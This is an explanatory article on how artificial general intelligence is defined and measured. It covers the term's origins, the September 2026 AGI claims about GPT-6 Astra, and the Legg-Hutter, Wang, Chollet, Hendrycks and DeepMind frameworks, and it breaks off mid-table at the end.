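# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and three markers used to judge it: continual learning, self-set checkable goals and reliable causal reasoning

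## What the term "artificial general intelligence" is meant to pick out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with broad ability across domains, unlike a system that does one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. Definitions differ on how broad that ability has to be and how well the system has to do each task. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguishes AGI by its capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and to carry knowledge from one setting into another without retraining for each task. IEEE adds that there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI.

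The vagueness has consequences outside research. The prospect of AGI has drawn very large investments, and some government strategies refer to it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the definition chosen could change how these policies apply.

### Where the term came from

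The founders of AI research had machines of broad ability in mind in the 1950s, before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. In 1970 one of them, Marvin Minsky, predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

The earliest known use of the phrase is in a 1997 paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that self-replicating molecular factories and AGI would upset the balance between military powers. If machines could run weapons production without people, each side would feel pressure to start building before the other did. His argument depended on machines being able to take over jobs that otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine or a factory to planning a battle, and not on whether they were conscious or resembled a brain.

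The phrase spread by a different route. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence. He explained in an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that this was because AI for a single task is real AI too. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

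The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to that term. It implied that other systems were weak, which seemed needlessly dismissive of programs like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim, which Goertzel traces to John Searle, that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Another attraction of the new name was that it echoed the "g factor", psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others. Goertzel was not entirely satisfied with the name, and concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

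The term "artificial general intelligence" was a reaction against work on single-task systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Mitchell describes AGI as a rallying word for computer scientists who felt, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, that their field had become absorbed in mastering single tasks and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on games, although work on games later helped to advance the whole field.

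The term also covers less than it once did. Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. The definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could meet such a definition without being able to grease a car, which was part of Minsky's prediction.

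### Generality and level of performance

The range of things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser illustrates the difference with two machines in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article from September 2026. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, because it can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate but general, because people could put almost any request to them.

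Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that generality is enough for AGI and that AGI therefore arrived with language models. He argued this in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford University. To do the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word well across all of written text, a system has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. It thereby gains abilities that nobody trained into it directly and can handle an open-ended range of requests. Musser raises the difficulty that language is a separate faculty in people, since patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

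Common usage now combines generality with superhuman ability. The researchers who took up the term in the 2000s expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but they called such machines artificial superintelligence (ASI). Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. As a result, two people can agree about everything a system does but disagree about whether AGI arrived with the early language models or has yet to arrive.

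Neither dimension is a simple scale. A system may be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others (a "jagged profile"), so a single level describes it badly. On breadth, the psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, artificial or natural, arguing that abilities trade off against each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, generality can only be a matter of degree. The term AGI could still be useful, but there would probably be no sharp line between AGI and everything else.

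Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and that it should learn much better than a person from far less reading. On this view, how a system acquired its abilities also matters, so a broad and highly capable system could still fail to qualify.

### Models, harnesses and agents

Most of the systems in dispute in 2026 are language models with other software around them. A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights, and developers normally freeze them when they release the model. The context is the material available to the model at a given moment, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results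 of earlier steps. Information in the context can change what the model does next, but it doesn't change the weights.

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and carries out the model's actions. An agent is a model working through a harness on a multi-step task. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The harness performs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

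These distinctions matter because a claim about AGI has to be about a particular system, and it is easy to be vague about which one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the research society that publishes the field's journal, gives two examples involving GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. On one benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A single model also can't necessarily do everything that a company's models can do together. When OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it.

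### Definitions, markers, tests and forecasting criteria

Arguments about AGI often confuse four things that have different purposes. One is a definition, which states what AGI is. A well-known example is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A marker is an ability that people take as evidence of AGI, whether or not a definition requires it. One example is continual learning, which means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. The charter's definition does not mention learning, but people learn much of what they need for a job while doing it. Someone who accepts that definition therefore has reason to be more impressed by a system that improves as it works than by one that retains nothing from one day to the next.

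An operational definition defines a term by a procedure that yields a score or a verdict. Alan Turing offered a test in place of a definition in 1950, when he set aside the question of what intelligence is and proposed asking whether a person could tell a machine's conversation from a human's. In another test, the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It is easy to see whether the machine has succeeded, but much harder to see what success would imply about its grasp of an unrelated subject such as tax law.

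A forecasting criterion is a rule that settles a prediction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who disagreed about where AI would stand at the end of 2027, drew up ten substantially different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would count as strong evidence of generality. The threshold lets both sides recognise the result without defining general intelligence, and seven or nine might have worked as well.

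### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Five months earlier, he had described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). Before the launch, he did not specify which model would qualify, telling Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

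At the briefing, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer served as a trigger in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The contract was OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. While it was in force, it gave both companies a legal reason to care exactly what counted as AGI.

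Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed on 6 September by posting that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, and in August he had told investors that the milestone was senseless. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so Huang was also praising his own product. AGI Society observes that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Their statements are therefore hard to refute and give readers rather little information about Astra.

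OpenAI's own documents do not settle what the term means, since the company has used more than one definition. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) cites the charter's wording about economically valuable work in discussing the release. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) uses another OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that the charter's wording contains a value judgement about which work counts, and that the other definition does not specify which humans, what tasks or what tools are meant.

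OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was very poorly defined. He had already called it "not a super-useful term" in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). On a podcast covered by Windows Central, he also said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter does define AGI.

The researchers who rejected Brockman's claim did so for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities and doubted that Astra does so. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson thinks that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough for anyone to judge the claim. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does what he could do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.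 Agüera y Arcas, who considers generality alone sufficient for AGI, would presumably say that the announcement came several years late. More facts about Astra might change Walsh's or Goertzel's mind, but they would do little to settle Johnson's objection or change Agüera y Arcas's view.

### Three markers

Researchers often mention three abilities when they discuss what current systems lack or what would be decisive. Continual learning means improving from experience without losing earlier abilities. Setting one's own checkable goals means choosing what to pursue, where someone can verify success by a procedure that doesn't rely on the system's own claims. Reliable causal reasoning means consistently making correct predictions about what an action would change, rather than noticing which things tend to occur together.

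These markers come from different fields. Continual learning comes from research on neural networks, which tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new. The question of goals comes from work on autonomous agents and open-ended learning, and causal reasoning comes from statistics, computer science and the philosophy of science. The three are not an agreed set. IEEE's list of the abilities that people most often name as missing includes continual learning and causal reasoning, but its third item is persistent memory rather than goals.

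## Definitions based on learning in unfamiliar environments

Some researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns to handle situations its designers did not prepare it for. On this approach, skill at chess is weak evidence of intelligence in a program built to play chess. Three such definitions come up repeatedly in the literature on AGI. One is by Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The others are by Pei Wang and François Chollet. All three define intelligence rather than AGI, but other researchers often treat them as definitions of AGI.

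### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence have in common. Most describe an individual trying to succeed at something in surroundings they don't fully know. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They use "agent" to mean anything that takes in information and acts on it, including a person.

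In their framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from experience what brings reward. Suppose a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

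Legg and Hutter then define the universal intelligence of an agent as a sum over all environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
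- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer that whoever uses the measure has to choose beforehand.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. They point out that intelligence tests also rely on this principle. For example, the correct answer for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*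 (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them.

The formula puts some simple systems in a plausible order. Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless in every environment except chess, which is fairly complex. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations does better, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighted by simplicity and by the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is less clear where people rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

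### The choice of reference machine

An example with three environments shows how the measure works and how it can go wrong. On one reference machine, environments A, B and C have complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. On another, the shortest program for A takes only 1 bit, while B and C are unchanged. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

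| Environment | Weight, first machine | Weight, other machine | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score, first machine | | | 0.25 | 0.2625 |
| Score, other machine | | | 0.5 | 0.4125 |

On the first machine, the generalist wins narrowly, scoring 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.2625 against the specialist's 0.25. On the other machine, the specialist wins by 0.5 to 0.4125, although both agents behave the same way as before. The specialist leads once the weight of A exceeds about 0.28, so a small change in that weight is enough to reverse the ranking.

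One general-purpose computer can simulate another by running a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines can change a program's length by only a limited number of bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could still change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can. There is also a machine on which AIXI, supposedly the ideal agent, scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

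The proof about AIXI uses an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. A suitably contrived machine gives this environment nearly all of the weight, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on one arbitrary move. Leike and Hutter make AIXI's first action the one that leads to hell.

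Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that when a system only has to predict a sequence, a change of machine alters the limit on its errors by no more than a constant. The change can do more harm to an agent that acts, because such an agent learns mainly about the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions imply that any departure from routine will be disastrous, it may never try one and discover that the assumptions were wrong.

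The machines in these proofs are unnatural, and a principled rule that excluded them would rescue the measure. One proposal is to allow only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but Leike and Hutter observe that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This removes much of the appeal of universal intelligence, which had seemed not to depend on anyone's culture or preferences.

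The measure can also only be approximated, because no algorithm can compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those will eventually produce an answer and which will run for ever. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

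Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, even though no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison fairly defends the formula as an account of what intelligence is, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether a particular system qualifies.

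### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

AIXI needs unlimited computing power, but Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, thinks limits are central to intelligence. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition Legg and Hutter quote.

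Wang uses "insufficiency" to mean that the system has finite processing capacity, that tasks can arrive at any moment and have to be done in time, and that a new task or piece of information may be about anything. A doctor who has to treat an unfamiliar illness before the test results are back faces these conditions, while a program that sorts a list does not, because it has a complete procedure and enough time to carry it out.

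Wang's 2019 article *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* sets out four criteria for a good working definition, adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The definition should be close to the ordinary use of the word, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research, and be as simple as possible. These criteria can conflict. Wang's definition is short and excludes any system whose response to each task is fixed, however good the responses are. Many people would call a strong chess program intelligent, so this boundary departs somewhat from ordinary use. The definition also doesn't supply a score, so it is hard to say whether one adaptive system is more intelligent than another.

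Legg and Hutter object that the clause about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. It is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources. But if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. They add that a rat that could solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

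The imaginary computer is a better counterexample to Wang's definition than the rat. The rat is a weak one because the definition requires a system to cope with limits but gives no extra credit for using fewer resources. Someone who shares Wang's view could reply that a machine with unlimited time can try every possibility, so it doesn't need intelligence. Legg and Hutter partly agree, writing elsewhere in the same paper that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence. Their measure also gives an agent a higher score for learning quickly from data, but it doesn't account for how much computation the agent uses.

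### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring progress by skill at particular tasks, which developers can increase with built-in knowledge or more training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. In an extreme case, a program could store a good action for each of an enormous number of situations in a video game, and respond to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. Given enough data, it could play the game very well with hardly any ability to generalise.

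Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where the skills are at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty. Priors are what the system already has when it begins to learn a task. Each task contributes roughly the following amount to the system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over a chosen scope of tasks, giving more weight to more important tasks. It measures priors as the share of the information in a good solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant, new information the system receives while learning. If one learner masters a game in ten rounds and another needs a hundred, the ninety further rounds that the quick learner may have played don't count as experience.

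Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the final test requires something other than the simplest rule that would have worked in training. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails when −0.1 also turns out to be true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled −0.1 correctly.

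For example, suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience worth 0.3 and the other 0.7. The quicker learner's contribution is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and the slower one's is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5, although both would get the same score on a test of skill alone.

Chollet separates the process of learning from the skill that results. When developers train a neural network to play a game, he regards the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as only its product. This makes his definition awkward to apply to systems that have stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which measures learning per unit of energy, points out that such a system has zero efficiency at acquiring new abilities but not zero intelligence, so it uses a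 separate quantity for what a system has already learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, similarly doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. Chollet wanted a definition that would be useful for research and does not claim that his is the one true definition.

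Legg and Hutter wanted a single absolute measure of intelligence for all possible agents, but Chollet thinks a measure only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that the only range we can sensibly use at present is the one that matters to people. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to be good at many sports, but no amount of fitness would let someone live on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, which resembles the navigation they evolved to do, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route.

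ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks based on Chollet's work, has turned his account into a definition of AGI. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published after Astra's release in September 2026, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition sets a threshold at the human level, whereas Chollet's 2019 paper treats general intelligence as a matter of degree.

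Whether a system reaches the threshold depends on what efficiency means. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle-like environments, ARC Prize measures how much experience a system needs by counting its actions. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence of efficient learning within those environments. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the environments have fixed rules and a narrow format, while the definition covers any skill a person can acquire. Counting actions also omits the part of Chollet's formula that accounts for the priors a system brings from training, and includes only the experience it gains during the test. Chollet had warned against using such a test to compare people with systems that have more extensive priors.

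### Learning is required, but choosing goals is not

All three definitions require learning. An agent can't do well across Legg and Hutter's environments without finding out which one it is in, a system that never adapts fails Wang's definition, and Chollet measures only the acquisition of skill. This gives some support for treating continual learning as a marker of AGI, but two of the definitions don't require a system to retain what it learns from one task to the next. Chollet assumes for simplicity that a system starts each new task with a blank state. A system could therefore score well on his formula while forgetting each task before it began the next, although he says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. Legg and Hutter's formula scores each environment separately. Wang's definition fits continual learning best, because new tasks keep arriving while the system is running.

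The definitions require much less where goals are concerned. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the reward, so the agent has to discover what earns reward but never has to decide what is worth pursuing. Legg and Hutter concede that reward might more naturally belong inside the agent, as pain does in a person who touches something hot. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. They also mention a separate goal system that would interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they made it part of the environment.

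Chollet makes the scoring rule part of the task and explicitly leaves aside why a system would want a high score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, accordingly describes his approach as indifferent to whether a system sets its own goals. Wang's short definition doesn't specify where goals come from either.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that a system can become skilled at a fixed benchmark without helping to construct the tasks, whereas living things also have to keep themselves going. Its modified version of Chollet's measure divides the gain in competence by the data, energy, development and time used to achieve it, then multiplies the result by how well the system has maintained the conditions for its own existence. This is a reasonable way to measure agency in organisms, but it's less clear why a machine that learns any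 task as quickly as a person should count as less intelligent because it depends on people to keep it running.

### The objection that nothing is truly general

A more radical criticism is that no feasible system is general, so AGI is the wrong target. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make this criticism in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They first argue that people aren't general either, and seem so only because we don't notice what we can't do. For example, we consider Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess, but an ordinary chess program can beat him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

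They then require a useful definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. A system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They find Chollet's definition inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and they consider limited generality a contradiction in terms.

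As a replacement, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that one problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard similarly argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start without the knowledge of our world that engineers give to a self-driving car. AIXI would still beat the car's software in environments unrelated to driving.

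In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already argued that the claim about people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides seem to be right about their own version of generality. Hassabis and Musk assume resources that no person has, while Goldfeder and colleagues count every possible problem, including the vast majority that nobody will ever need to solve.

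The objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter answered this in 2007. The theorem assumes that all problems count equally, but their formula gives more weight to simple environments. The argument about finite energy has a similar problem, because a system can divide its effort unevenly and use what it learns from one task to help with another. Universal intelligence is also a matter of degree, so a finite system can score higher or lower than other systems even though it can't reach the maximum.

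The proposed replacement is also closer to AGI than its name suggests, because a system that could learn to exceed people at anything they do would have at least the breadth that ARC Prize asks for. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles Chollet's, and part of their disagreement with him is over the word "general". They think the word matters because it encourages researchers to imitate people. But speed of learning has a weakness as a measure, because developers could make a system learn a task quickly by giving it most of the relevant knowledge in advance. Chollet's formula was designed to avoid this problem.

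Researchers disagree more substantially about whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task, unless it contained specialised parts. They may well be right about peak performance. But a definition of AGI doesn't have to require the best performance on each task, and a system with specialised parts could still be general in what it can do. If generality is a matter of degree, as Chollet thinks, the practical problem is to decide which tasks should count and how well a system has to do them.

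## Definitions based on human abilities and human work

Some researchers decide which tasks should count by comparing AI systems with people's mental abilities, and others by comparing them with the work that people do for a living. Both groups have to choose which people to compare the systems with, and how to judge a system that is better than those people at some things and much worse at others.

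### The ten-domain score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has shaped almost all major clinical intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and looking for results that tend to go together. For example, if people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on others, the tests probably draw on the same ability.

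The framework has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
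| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
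| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The models scored zero on every kind of long-term memory storage task, from remembering a person's name the next day to following a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this lack of storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a model that stores nothing has to learn the context again in every interaction.

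The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and can reword the questions to catch a model that was trained on the answers. The definition should therefore go out of date more slowly than an ordinary benchmark, but two graders could reach different totals. In August 2026, the project site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores don't cover models released in 2026.

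### Whether to add the scores together

A system that gets full marks in nine domains and none for long-term memory storage scores 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. A system that gets nine-tenths of the marks in every domain also scores 90%. The second system would resemble a fairly able adult, while the first would remember nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, comparing such a memory failure to amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

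Other ways of combining the ten scores have their own problems. One way is to use the lowest score, on the theory that a mind can only be as good as its weakest part. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide GPT-5's large gains in mathematics and reasoning. Another is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. This also gives zero to any system with a zero in one domain. But if a system had full marks in the other nine domains, raising that zero to 1% would raise its geometric mean from zero to 63%. It's hard to see why such a small improvement should make so much difference.

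Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and reducing the others proportionally would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 51%.

How the domain scores are combined makes no difference at 100%, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach it. But 100% is a stricter threshold than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree would not be enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. A deaf person, for example, would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, but this is no reason to doubt that person's general intelligence. The total is a reasonable summary of how many human abilities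 a system has acquired, but no particular score is an obvious cutoff for AGI.

### Profiles without a total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid an overall total. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech or movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
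- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Speed is not on the list, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

To build a profile, researchers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of these people that the system outperforms. If a system is at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, the profile shows both figures. Burnell and colleagues regard a result below the median in any faculty as a significant weakness. They would still want further scrutiny of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

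The paper doesn't grade any real systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create better tests.

The two groups also disagree about harnesses. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. They concede that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever somebody improved its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of historical knowledge would also measure little more than the ability to search if the system could look up the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids, which they call "capability contortions".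 For example, developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model very long inputs, which takes a lot of computation and, they argue, fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, a test lasting weeks would expose the weakness, and there would be no need to exclude the workaround in advance.

### DeepMind's levels of AGI

An earlier group at Google DeepMind, which also included Shane Legg, proposed a set of levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper rates systems by performance and separately classifies them as narrow or general.

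| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Paying people online to do small tasks |
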